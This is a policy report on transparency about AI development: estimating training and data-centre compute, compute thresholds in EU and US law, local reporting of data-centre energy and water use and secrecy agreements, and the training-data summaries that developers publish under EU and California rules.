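Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Where it had other evidence, such as a known number of chips, the cooling model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. These results slightly overstate the model's accuracy because Epoch had tuned it partly on the same reference data. Epoch also knew the true cooling capacity in only two cases. Going by product specifications alone, the model could be wrong by a factor of two.

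Several independent sources help in estimating a building's power. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six, which gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147. Misidentifying the cooling equipment causes much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch initially mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. It noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a smaller error might have gone unnoticed. Epoch can't use its cooling model on Amazon's standard buildings, which can each hold tens of thousands of chips, because they have no obvious cooling fans outside.

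The method's coverage has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44% across 86 sites, and by 3 December the estimate was 46%. The 90% interval for the December estimate is 30% to 79%, so Epoch may be missing anywhere from a fifth to most of the world's AI compute. Sites below 100 megawatts are particularly easy to miss.

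Satellite pictures are good evidence of whether a company has built what it said it would. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that company announcements didn't always match what was visible on the ground at a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. The study also notes that no picture shows the chips, and describes a 2024 argument by Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz that the number of chips, their type and their power use are all difficult to determine from satellite pictures.

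Even a perfect estimate of a building's computing power may not show who uses it. According to Epoch AI, AI companies' rental deals for particular sites are often secret. Meta and Google also divide the chips they own between their AI labs and other work, which at Meta includes choosing which posts and adverts people see.

OpenAI's published power totals make its computing power much easier to estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses assumptions about the mix of chips to convert the 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Media reports of OpenAI's spending on cloud computing lead to a similar estimate. But OpenAI's total presumably excludes chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Including them might add about 25%, or 50% at most. These chips need to be counted when measuring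 how much people use OpenAI's models, but not when measuring OpenAI's capacity for research.

The table shows what each kind of figure is good for and how close outsiders can get to it.

| Figure | What it tells a reader | What it leaves out | From outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the final training run | The size of the run that produced the model | Experiments, and earlier runs on the same model | Within about 10% if parameters and tokens are public; otherwise perhaps a factor of 30 |
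| Compute including experiments | What it took to find the method as well as apply it | Which experiments mattered | Company only |
| Chips by type | The most computing a company or site could do | How long the chips ran, and how hard | Roughly, if the cooling is visible |
| Provider | Whose data centre has the electricity meter | Which site, and what share of it | Sometimes, from contracts and news |
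| Energy | Electricity use, and a basis for estimating carbon | How much computing the energy paid for | A ceiling for a site; company or provider only for a model |
| Split between research, training and inference | Whether compute goes into new models or into serving users | Absolute amounts, if the company gives only percentages | Company only, apart from rough guesses based on spending |

A disclosure rule could rely partly on outsiders to estimate the size of large data centers and concentrate on what only companies know. The most valuable items would be the total computing power used for each model, the total used for experiments and the split by purpose. If the rule also required the chip type, hours and average speed behind each total, readers could recalculate it.

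### What the law requires

The EU has the broadest reporting duty. In Annex XI of the AI Act, the European Union (2024) requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computational resources they used for training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A developer that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from compute, but that estimate adds no independent information. Developers must give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on request. The code of practice from the European Commission (2025) also covers what developers should give firms that build on their models, but the Act's list for those firms doesn't include training compute. Developers of open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless their model poses "systemic risk". The exemption covers projects like Apertus,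 which has published far more about its compute than the leading companies.

The Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The European Commission estimates that a training run of this size costs tens of millions of euros. A developer that crosses the threshold has two weeks to notify the AI Office, and its compute estimate must be accurate to within 30%, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). That margin is smaller than the average gap between the two methods in the 23-model comparison, though a developer with its own logs should do better than outsiders. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the notice may be due before training ends if the developer can foresee crossing the threshold. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know this one to three weeks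 before the main run begins, because spending that much money requires planning. The AI Office has had full enforcement powers since August 2026.

American state laws use compute mainly to decide which developers they cover. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of such models have to publish a report with each release. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law doesn't require anyone to report the compute figure itself. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and also concentrates on safety plans and incidents.

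President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 50,000 H100s at the 8-bit precision that Epoch uses. Officials would have learned from the cluster reports who had the capacity for a large training run before the run took place. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal rule had replaced it by the end of that year.

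These compute rules directly give the public almost no information. When a company publishes a report because SB 53 requires it, readers can infer that training the model took more than 10²⁶ operations, but not whether it took twice that many or fifty times as many.

### Why training compute predicts less than it used to

Legislators chose training compute because it tracked capability fairly well and because developers know how much they plan to use before they have a model to test. During pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, more compute reliably brings better predictions. Erben and colleagues reproduce an analysis of 231 language models that shows this clearly. Compute is a weaker guide to how well a model does on any one task.

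The later stages of training have also grown. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta used about 1% as much compute to teach Llama 3 405B from example answers as to pre-train it. About 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, went to the stages after pre-training. Much of this later training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. R1's reasoning improved far more than a 20% share would suggest. Erben and colleagues admit that this is a single case and that they wouldn't have predicted it a year earlier. Closed developers have published little about how they divide compute between training stages, so it is hard to say how typical R1 was.

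A small amount of well-chosen training can also improve a model substantially. In one study, researchers raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68%, using about 2% as much compute as its original training. Smaller models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects, so large pre-training runs still matter.

Compute used for inference weakens the link further. Apertus 1.5, for example, has an optional "thinking" mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Training compute is the same whether the mode is on or off, but Xu and colleagues found that turning it on raised the 8-billion-parameter model's results in mathematical reasoning by up to 20 points. Its score on MMMU, a test that combines images with university-level questions, rose from 39.8% to 52.2%, while its score on reading charts fell from 78.7% to 66.0%.

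It is difficult to know where to set a threshold. More efficient methods let developers build the same abilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower it, but growing budgets also push unremarkable models over it, which is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues favoured raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year, so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A model with dangerous abilities that was trained with less compute would then escape the automatic test, although the Commission can still designate such a model on other grounds. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy", as the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes. Nobody has yet proposed a better measure that is available before training starts, but compute works better for deciding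 which models to examine than for judging how dangerous they are.

Any definition also gives developers a reason to shift work into whatever it leaves out. The AI Act counts computing meant to improve a model before deployment, and California counts training and later modifications. Neither counts inference compute, the computing a model does while it answers a user. A developer can therefore make its product more capable by using more computing per answer, without changing any total reported by law. If developers published the inference compute used for each test score alongside the score, readers could see how much of an improvement came from the extra computing.

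## Reporting on data centre sites

Outsiders could check a data centre's electricity and water use far more easily than the training compute of a single model, because the site has an address, an electricity meter and a water connection. The operator and the local utilities already hold most of the figures. People who live nearby often see none of them until their council is about to vote, and sometimes the vote takes place before they have seen any.

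### What a town needs to know, and when

Until a permit is issued, a town can refuse a project or attach conditions, such as a limit on water use. AI Now Institute's *Transparency*, a guide for governments, recommends that permit applications state the site's expected energy and water use, noise, on-site emissions, jobs and tax breaks, and name every company involved. One site can have a land developer, an operator that runs the building, a financier and a cloud company that sells computing to hundreds of others. Residents who know only the landowner's name can't look up the operator's record in other towns.

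Developers sometimes apply for permits before finding a tenant, so even they don't know who will use the site. AI Now advises cities to reject any application if the developer can't account for the site's projected resource use. Commissioners in Mooresville, North Carolina, refused to support a $30 billion project without knowing which company was behind it.

A town needs to know both a data centre's annual electricity use and its peak demand. Fuel use and emissions depend mostly on the annual total, but utilities must build power lines and power stations for the hour of highest demand. Neighbours also need to know how many backup generators a site has and how often they may run. Nebraska Legislature's *Natural Resources Session Review 2026* (2026) describes a new rule that power suppliers must make large customers cut their use or run on-site generators during grid emergencies. This helps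 the grid, but the generators can put exhaust into the local air.

Grid planners have a different problem because many proposed data centres never open. If a utility builds for one that doesn't, its other customers may have to pay. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes special tariffs for large customers and other measures to screen out speculative projects. The US Energy Department argued in a filing that continuously tracking whether projects open, shrink or disappear would help assign the cost of new power stations to the right customers (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Developers would therefore have to keep updating their forecasts after the permit stage.

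Making data centres cover the energy costs they cause has unusually broad support in Congress. *House passes bill to shield households from data center energy costs* (Merino, 2026) reports that the House passed a bill to do this in September 2026, and *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades* (Hale, 2026) gives the vote as 417 to 3. Residents would still need the utility's cost figures to see whether such a rule was working.

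### Turning PUE and WUE into quantities

Operators often describe a site with two ratios. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 20% to the computers' energy use. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres of water the site uses for each kilowatt-hour its computers use.

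Suppose that a site has 100 megawatts of computers running at full power all year, a PUE of 1.2 and a WUE of 1.8:

Computers: 100 MW × 8,760 hours = 876 GWh

Whole site: 876 GWh × 1.2 ≈ 1,051 GWh

Water: 876,000,000 kWh × 1.8 litres ≈ 1.6 billion litres

The water calculation uses the computers' energy. Multiplying the site's total energy by 1.8 instead would give 1.9 billion litres, which is 20% too high. Computers sit idle some of the time. If they averaged 70% of full power, the site would use about 736 GWh and 1.1 billion litres at the same ratios.

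Neither ratio is much use to a town without the totals. If the operator doubled the site to 200 megawatts and improved its PUE to 1.1, it could advertise better efficiency while using 83% more electricity. The ratios also trade off against each other, because evaporative cooling usually saves electricity but uses more water, so an operator that publishes only one ratio can choose the one that makes the site look better.

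Annual water totals don't show how use varies by season. Our site averages 4.3 million litres a day over the year. If it evaporates water only during the four hottest months, it draws about 13 million litres a day in those months, with the same WUE and annual total. Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) compares 17 state measures, and only eight mention peak or maximum use. One of the eight, Minnesota's HF 16, is already law. It lets a state agency ask for a proposed site's expected water use on the maximum day, in the maximum month and in an average year, which a water supplier could use for planning.

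Definitions also differ. Most of these measures count only water used on site, but California's AB 2619 would also count water withdrawn to generate the site's electricity. In Caltech's version, another Californian bill, AB 1577, defines WUE as total water divided by the water the computers use. This leaves out energy, so the result couldn't be compared with anyone else's WUE. Congress has begun to work on standard measurements. Davidson (2026) reports in *House committee advances data center study bill* that a House committee approved a bill for this by 34 votes to 1 in June.

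### The rules so far

Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted 473 data centre bills in the 2026 US state and federal sessions. By the end of July, 47 had passed, all of them in the states. Twelve of those involved collecting data or commissioning a study. The table compares the main reporting schemes.

| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Sites covered | What operators report | What the public sees |
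|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | In force | 500 kW or more of computing equipment | Annual energy, water and waste heat | National and EU totals |
| Nebraska LB 1010 | In force | Data centres in the state | Owners, address, size, annual electricity and water | Facts about each site |
| Durbin's bill | Introduced in the Senate | Peak demand of 25 MW or more | Monthly energy and water, water source, PUE, WUE, five-year projections | Regional totals |
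| Vindman's bill | Introduced in the House | Large data centres, existing and proposed | Owners, energy, water, costs passed to customers, NDAs | Information published by a federal agency |
| McIver's bill | Introduced in the House | AI data centres of any size | Location, resources needed, environmental impact | The full notice, 180 days ahead |
| Federal energy survey | Proposed | 1 MW or more of computing equipment | Annual energy use and site characteristics | National statistics |

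The EU's scheme is based on a 2023 directive that requires operators to publish each site's figures, except where the law protects trade secrets. Under the Commission's detailed rules from 2024, operators send their figures to a European database, but officials keep every individual site's figures confidential and publish only totals, in effect treating all site figures as trade secrets.

Operators have some reason to worry about disclosing energy figures. A competitor who knew our site's annual total and PUE could work out that its computers draw 100 megawatts, and from that estimate roughly how many chips it has. But outsiders can already make that estimate for many sites from the cooling equipment, and a competitor would probably gain little from knowing how much water a site drew in August. The EU has also signed the Aarhus Convention, which gives the public a right to environmental information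 that authorities hold, and blanket secrecy is difficult to reconcile with that right.

Nebraska went further towards disclosure. Its legislature passed LB 1010 by 49 votes to none, and the governor signed it on 17 April 2026, according to BillSponsor's *Nebraska Legislature Bill 1010* (2026). Baird Holm's *Nebraska Legislature Approves Bills Regulating Energy Storage Resources, Data Centers* (2026) gave its effective date as 17 July. Operators report each year to a state department and a legislative committee. Bold Alliance's *Data Centers in Nebraska* (2026), a guide for local organisers, lists the developers' and owners' names and the street address among the publicly available items. The head of the state department called the law a "great start" in Grist's *Nebraska wants data centers to come clean about water usage*. However, the water and electricity figures are annual, so a town can't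 use them to anticipate problems in a dry month.

Senator Dick Durbin's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* would provide more detail within each year, because operators would report their energy and water use for every month. They would also name their water source, project their energy and water use for the next five years, and say how they generate any power of their own. Anyone planning a new site of 25 megawatts or more would have to file projections too, but the bill sets no deadline for filing them before a permit decision.

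Under Durbin's bill, operators would normally report to their state, or to federal agencies if the state has no programme. The fine for negligent breaches in the federal system would be $20,000 a day. If our example site pays 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $173,000 a day, so the fine would add about 12%, which an operator might accept to keep its data secret. Representative Eugene Vindman's Data Center Oversight Act would allow fines of up to $1 million a day, including for incomplete or misleading reports, according to *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026). It would also make companies disclose whether the site's owners had signed secrecy agreements with public officials.

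Republicans have also proposed reporting rules. Texas Scorecard's *Rep. Roy Files Legislation To Track Data Center Water and Energy Use* describes a bill covering data centres that receive federal support or faster federal permits. *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Representative Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, introduced a broader bill in December. It would make a project's expected demand public and let residents comment before officials decide on a permit.

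### The federal energy survey

The United States currently has no complete official count of data centres' electricity use. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), produced at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates the national total using data from three market-research firms.

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, is trying to replace such estimates with measurements. In March 2026, it launched voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It asked each of the 196 companies it identified there for figures on at least one site, so companies with several sites could choose which to report. The EIA told two senators that it planned to follow the pilots with a mandatory survey (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

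The EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would begin in 2027, go to about 1,400 respondents and take each just under nine hours a year. The notice doesn't specify whether companies would have to answer. Under the proposal, the EIA would publish only aggregate results, in line with a federal law that protects the confidentiality of statistical surveys. Comments close on 26 January 2027.

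Grid planners are getting more detail about large electricity users. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that US federal regulators have approved a requirement for utilities to list customers of 50 megawatts or more in a register of large loads. Congress also passed an act on 1 December requiring the EIA to add computing sites to one of its regular forms. Registers that rely on utilities could miss data centres with their own power plants, which AI Now points out may never connect to the grid. AI Now recommends that states review every project of 20 megawatts or more, wherever the power comes from.

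### What a regional total hides

A regional report on water use can hide the strain that one data centre puts on a town's supply, because it doesn't break the total down by town or month. Suppose that all the data centres in a region together use 30 billion litres of water a year, and our example site accounts for about 5% of that. If the site draws all of its water in four summer months from a town whose wells can supply 15 million litres a day, it takes about 86% of the town's supply in those months.

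Totals are adequate for a national energy forecast, and Congress could use them to decide whether data centres need special rules. But they don't let a council compare a developer's forecast with what the same operator used at its last three sites, which is probably the best check it has. KSL's *Utah senator proposes bills on data center transparency* describes two Senate bills from October. One would require a national report on data centres' water use every three months, and the other would give local governments expert advice from the Energy Department on particular impacts. For a town facing a vote, the advice would be much more useful than the national report.

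Durbin's bill offers a partial remedy by letting an affected local government ask for the reports on individual sites, but it doesn't settle whether that government may show them to residents. Under California's AB 1577, applicants would give their figures to the local planning agency. DLA Piper's *California bills and federal actions focus on data center water, energy* (2026) notes that officials couldn't disclose data about a specific customer, so a planning officer could know a site's energy use but be unable to share it with residents at a hearing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar bill in October 2025, citing a lack of understanding of its "full impact on businesses and the consumers of their technology".

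### Secrecy agreements and shell companies

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) typically comes before any public application. A developer asks county officials to promise secrecy before it reveals its plans. Officials who sign can discuss land, tax breaks and power lines with the developer for months, but can't tell their constituents about the talks. AI Now cites research by Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby, who found NDAs in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities that had an existing, approved or proposed data centre.

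Developers can hide a data centre project from people searching public records by setting up a new shell company to buy the land or apply for permits. The company often has a name that neighbours wouldn't recognise in the records.

*Why it's so hard to find information about Texas data centers* (Goldenstein and Foxhall, 2026) describes how Mason McCallister, an estate agent in rural Bells, Texas, about an hour north of Dallas, tried to find out whether a data centre was planned near his home. He became suspicious in 2025, when he noticed survey markers on nearby land. He found no announcement and nothing on the county's agendas, and several local officials told him they knew nothing about it. He searched property records and knocked on doors, his wife questioned the surveyors, and his grandmother asked a neighbour at church whether he had sold.

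McCallister eventually mapped the companies that had signed contracts with landowners around him, including Black Mountain, an energy and digital infrastructure group from Fort Worth. He then found a power plant permit in the name of another company with the same address, a sign that the data centre might generate its own electricity. Few residents have a professional's knowledge of property records and months to spend on them. Texas officials told Goldenstein and Foxhall that they, too, needed more information from the industry.

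Developers argue that disclosure can tip off competitors and affect negotiations over tax incentives. Landowners may also raise their prices when they learn that a rich company wants to buy. These are reasonable grounds for secrecy while a company is still comparing sites, but they weaken once it has the land under contract. They also don't justify hiding a site's water use from people about to vote on the site. Secrecy about incentives can hurt the public too, because towns that can't compare offers may bid against each other without knowing it.

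Most attempts to restrict NDAs have failed so far. Legislators in more than a dozen states introduced bills, which business groups opposed, and by 21 August only Delaware's had cleared the legislature (Miller, 2026, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*). The proposals vary in strength. Georgia's SB 421 would stop local governments from signing NDAs that cover electricity or water use, but the buyer's name could stay secret (NCEL, *Data Centers*). Michigan senators proposed limiting officials' power to sign NDAs (Jackson, 2026, *New data center regulations proposed in the Michigan Senate*), and the Pennsylvania House's *ENews Special Edition* describes a proposal to ban them outright.

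The committee version of the Florida Senate's *CS for CS for SB 484* (2026) banned nondisclosure agreements and set a fine of up to $1,000 for an agency that signed one. A developer could regard that as a trivial expense. The more useful provision made the agreements void, so an official who had signed one could speak without fear of a lawsuit.

Some local governments have set their own disclosure rules. Tucson, Arizona, requires all documents on a data centre project to be public 90 days before any public meeting. In surrounding Pima County, NDAs expire 90 days before a vote and all the details become public. This seems a sensible compromise, since a company can compare sites in private and residents still get three months to study the plans. It works only if the government has the figures and no trade-secret exemption covers them. AI Now therefore wants the law to exclude a site's energy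 and water use from trade-secret protection and to ban anonymous shell companies.

### Which rules would have helped in Bells

McCallister would have learned nothing from the proposed federal survey, because it would collect figures for the previous year and publish only statistics. Under Durbin's bill, McCallister's county could have asked for the developer's projections once the developer had filed them, but the developer might already have bought the land by then.

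Representative LaMonica McIver's *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* would require a company to notify local elected officials and the public at least 180 days before taking a "definitive step", such as signing a binding power contract, starting to clear the ground or ordering generators that it can't cancel. The company would also have to put up signs at the site and post letters to people nearby, and it couldn't use an NDA with any government body. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce these rules. *McIver Introduces Bill to Stop Surprise AI Data Center Development* (2026), from McIver's office, describes the bill's aim as informing communities before companies finalise their deals.

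The bill leaves a gap at the point where McCallister's search began. A land contract counts as a definitive step only if the land is "specifically zoned or designated" for an AI data centre. A developer could buy ordinary farmland, ask for rezoning later, and argue that the duty to disclose hadn't begun. Closing the gap would require developers to announce a purchase six months before signing, which would invite competitors to outbid them and owners to demand more. A better trigger might be the first application for rezoning, power, water or an environmental permit, because by then the company has usually secured the land and the town can still refuse.

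## Describing training data

A resident worried about a data centre can start from its address, but an illustrator who suspects that a company trained an image model on her drawings has no similar starting point. The company may have copied the drawings from a site she has never visited, and she can't look through its files.

### Five levels of disclosure

Shen and colleagues distinguish five levels of data disclosure, from a written description to a copy of the whole dataset. Suppose our illustrator has 200 drawings online, a few on her own website and the rest on a large portfolio site.

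The lowest level of disclosure is a description of the dataset, such as its size, its types of content and how the developer cleaned it. An illustrator might learn that it contains more than a billion images, including illustrations. Her drawings could well be among them, as could any other illustrator's, but she could not confirm this from the description.

A description of the supply chain covers who collected, sold, licensed and labelled the data, and on what terms. If the developer names a portfolio site as a source, an artist who posted her drawings there has good reason to suspect that they were used. But the developer may have copied only part of the site or filtered her drawings out. If the developer doesn't name the site, she still can't be sure her drawings weren't used, because other people may have reposted them elsewhere.

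A membership query would answer her question, but it is hard to decide what counts as the same drawing. A search for identical files would miss a cropped copy, and a looser search might mistake another artist's work for hers. Similarly, an inspector who searches text for exact strings of words will miss paraphrases and translations. She can't settle the matter by testing the model instead. Shen and colleagues point out that a model can memorise something without ever reproducing it, and can also complete a passage word for word without having trained on it.

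The next level is access to part of the data, such as a random sample, which would be of little use to her. Even if a dataset of a billion images includes all 200 of her drawings, a random sample of a million has only an 18% chance of containing one or more of them:

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

An auditor who wants to know whether the dataset represents people of all ages would need a much smaller sample. With 10,000 randomly chosen pictures of people, the auditor could usually estimate each age group's share to within about one percentage point.

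Even with full access, the illustrator would need someone to build her a search tool, because a billion images at 100 kilobytes each take up 100 terabytes. Using that tool, she would again be making membership queries.

The table sets some of Shen and colleagues' aims against these levels.

| Aim | Least disclosure that serves it |
|---|---|
| Avoid products trained on personal data | Description of the dataset |
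| Check that a developer licensed what it used | Description of the supply chain |
| Avoid products that rely on forced or underpaid labour | Description of the supply chain, including data workers |
| Find out whether a developer used one's own work or likeness | Membership query |
| Find out whether a model saw a test's questions in training | Membership query |
| Check that the data represents a population | Large random sample, or full access |

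The two main disclosure laws, in the EU and California, mostly require no more than the two levels of description. Shen and colleagues found no policy that required membership queries as of January 2026.

### The EU template

The EU's AI Act requires developers to summarize their training data on an official form, including for open-source models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form and the reasoning behind it.

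Developers start by ticking a size range for each type of data. For text, the choices are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000, and the top range includes both the original Apertus, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and GPT-6 Astra. Developers also describe the content and languages, and give the date they last collected data.

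The second part covers sources. Developers must name and link to every "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the material of its type that they took from public datasets. If a developer took 2 billion images from public datasets, the cut-off would be 60 million, so it would not have to name a collection of 5 million children's-book drawings.

Developers that copied data from websites themselves must name the crawler (the program that collected the pages), describe how it behaved and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. This list is the most promising item for our illustrator, because a big portfolio site would probably be on it even if her own website wasn't. But *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that it was unclear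 whether to count the top 10% separately for each type of data, and how to measure the amount of content. If developers ranked all sites together by file size, video sites could push image sites down the list.

The Commission asks for much less detail about private data. For licensed material, developers say only whether they have licences and for which types of data. They must name other private datasets only if it is already publicly known that they used them. The Commission also asks about user data, synthetic data and any other sources, such as scanned books or human labelling. In the last part, it asks how developers respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

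The Commission does not require developers to list individual works because the Act calls only for a "summary". It recommends that developers answer rights holders who ask about domains they have not listed, but developers are free to refuse.

### California's AB 2013

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released to the public since January 2022. According to Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), it also applies to companies that substantially change someone else's model, for example by fine-tuning it. The law lists 12 categories of information to disclose but provides no form to fill in. The table compares these categories with the EU's questions.

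| Subject | EU template | California's 12 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One of three ranges for each type of data | Number of data points, in general ranges |
| Content | Types of content; languages | Types of data points, including labels |
| Sources | Large public datasets, top crawled domains, crawler names | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Licensed data | Yes or no, and types of data | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets |
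| Copyright | How the developer respected opt-outs | Whether there is any copyrighted, trademarked or patented material |
| Personal data | Whether user data went into training, and from which services | Whether there is personal information; whether there is aggregate consumer information |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it | Whether the developer used it |
| Dates | Crawling period; latest collection date | Collection period; date of first use |
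| Purpose and processing | Removal of illegal content | How the data serves the system's purpose; cleaning and modification |

California asks about copyright and personal information more directly than the EU does, but a developer can answer most of its questions with a yes or a rough range. The bill's sponsors had wanted more disclosure. According to Shen and colleagues, legislators replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary", and precise counts with general ranges, after industry lobbyists objected, citing trade secrets and competition among other concerns. The final law doesn't define how much detail a high-level summary needs. xAI has sued to block the law despite these changes.

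### What developers posted in California

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few short paragraphs. It states that OpenAI used trillions of tokens, that some of the data may be copyrighted or personal, and that the company began collecting data in about 2018. It doesn't name any datasets, websites or business partners, or distinguish between models.

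Anthropic answered the 12 items one by one. According to Goodwin, it disclosed that it collects public web pages with a general-purpose crawler and that personal information gets into the data "incidentally", but it did not name any datasets. Google published a brief statement that covers everything from its advertising tools to YouTube and Gemini.

Midjourney, whose models generate images and video, is the most relevant to our illustrator. Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation* (2026) reports that the company used billions of items, some of which may be copyrighted and "used under fair use", an American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. She can infer that Midjourney doesn't believe it always needs an artist's consent, but she can't tell whether it has used any of her drawings.

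### What developers posted in the EU

The leading developers were slow to publish EU summaries. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four, plus a similar document from Microsoft. None of the four came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggested the big companies might be waiting for someone else to publish first. The count had reached 39 by 7 August, five days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80. The lab believes another 46 models should have a summary but couldn't find one for them.

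OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is more informative than its Californian counterpart. It names OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and one public dataset, Common Crawl. Common Crawl is a web archive published in dated editions, and OpenAI doesn't specify which it used, so a website owner can't tell which to check. The form calls for a list of domains, but OpenAI instead gives categories such as legal and government resources, community sites and "region-specific portals".

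OpenAI answered "no" when asked whether it had trained Astra on users' interactions with the model, but "yes" for its other services, which include ChatGPT. A ChatGPT user who read only the first answer could wrongly conclude that Astra wasn't trained on ChatGPT interactions. OpenAI also dates its crawled data from about March 2013, two years before the company existed and five years before the start date it gave California. It may have used data that others had collected earlier, but OpenAI doesn't explain the dates in either document.

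Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026) combines the EU form with extra questions that resemble California's. Microsoft describes the top 10% of domains as a mix of image hosts, blogs, social platforms, shops and regional sites, and says a few large platforms dominate. It evidently knows which platforms they are but doesn't name them. When asked about copyrighted material, Microsoft answered "yes" and referred readers to the section on private datasets, where it explains that the deals are confidential. The answer doesn't cover the images Microsoft crawled from social platforms, though many of those images are probably copyrighted too.

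Our illustrator would learn from Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) that the company used more than a billion images, including illustrations. When asked for its crawler's name, Midjourney replied that "deals are bound by confidentiality obligations", so she can't block that particular crawler from her website. When asked for the most relevant domains, it listed ".com, .org, and .net as well as other global sites". The Commission's instructions give "example.com" as a model answer, so this is hard to excuse as a misunderstanding.

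Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), for its Firefly Image Model 5, is much more useful. It links to a public dataset, OpenImages v7, which the illustrator could search. Naming a public dataset precisely can let people check whether it contains their work, much as a membership query would, with very little effort from the developer. Adobe also reports that it ran no crawlers and instead selected images that were in the public domain or free of copyright restrictions, and it names Flickr as the main site. But it doesn't itemise its licensed images or name its other private datasets, so the illustrator still couldn't rule out that Adobe had used her drawings.

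The AI Accountability Lab's grades reflect some of these differences. The lab scores each summary against up to 242 criteria and grades it separately for transparency and usefulness. The original Apertus summary received an A and an A+, Adobe a C+ and a B+, OpenAI's Astra a C+ and a D+, and Midjourney a D and a D+. But a summary can also get a good grade because the Commission asked for very little. Blankvoort and colleagues skip questions that don't apply, and Bria AI, which trained its image model only on licensed data, scored 87% and 95% because the form requires little information about licences.

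### Asking about one work

Rights holders have tried to get more specific answers. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), as introduced, would let copyright owners sue for at least $1,000 per violation if a developer failed to tell them which of their works it had used. In December 2025, an OpenAI representative urged California legislators not to require this disclosure, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). He argued that AI companies were working more closely with copyright holders, and cited OpenAI's contract with the Associated Press. An illustrator with 200 drawings usually can't learn about OpenAI's plans by negotiating with it, as a news agency can.

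Shen and colleagues accept a stronger objection, that membership queries are expensive to provide and could reveal how a developer builds its datasets. A competitor with unlimited queries could test one website after another until it knew roughly which sites the data came from. The developer could reduce that risk by accepting queries only from people who can show that they own the work they ask about.

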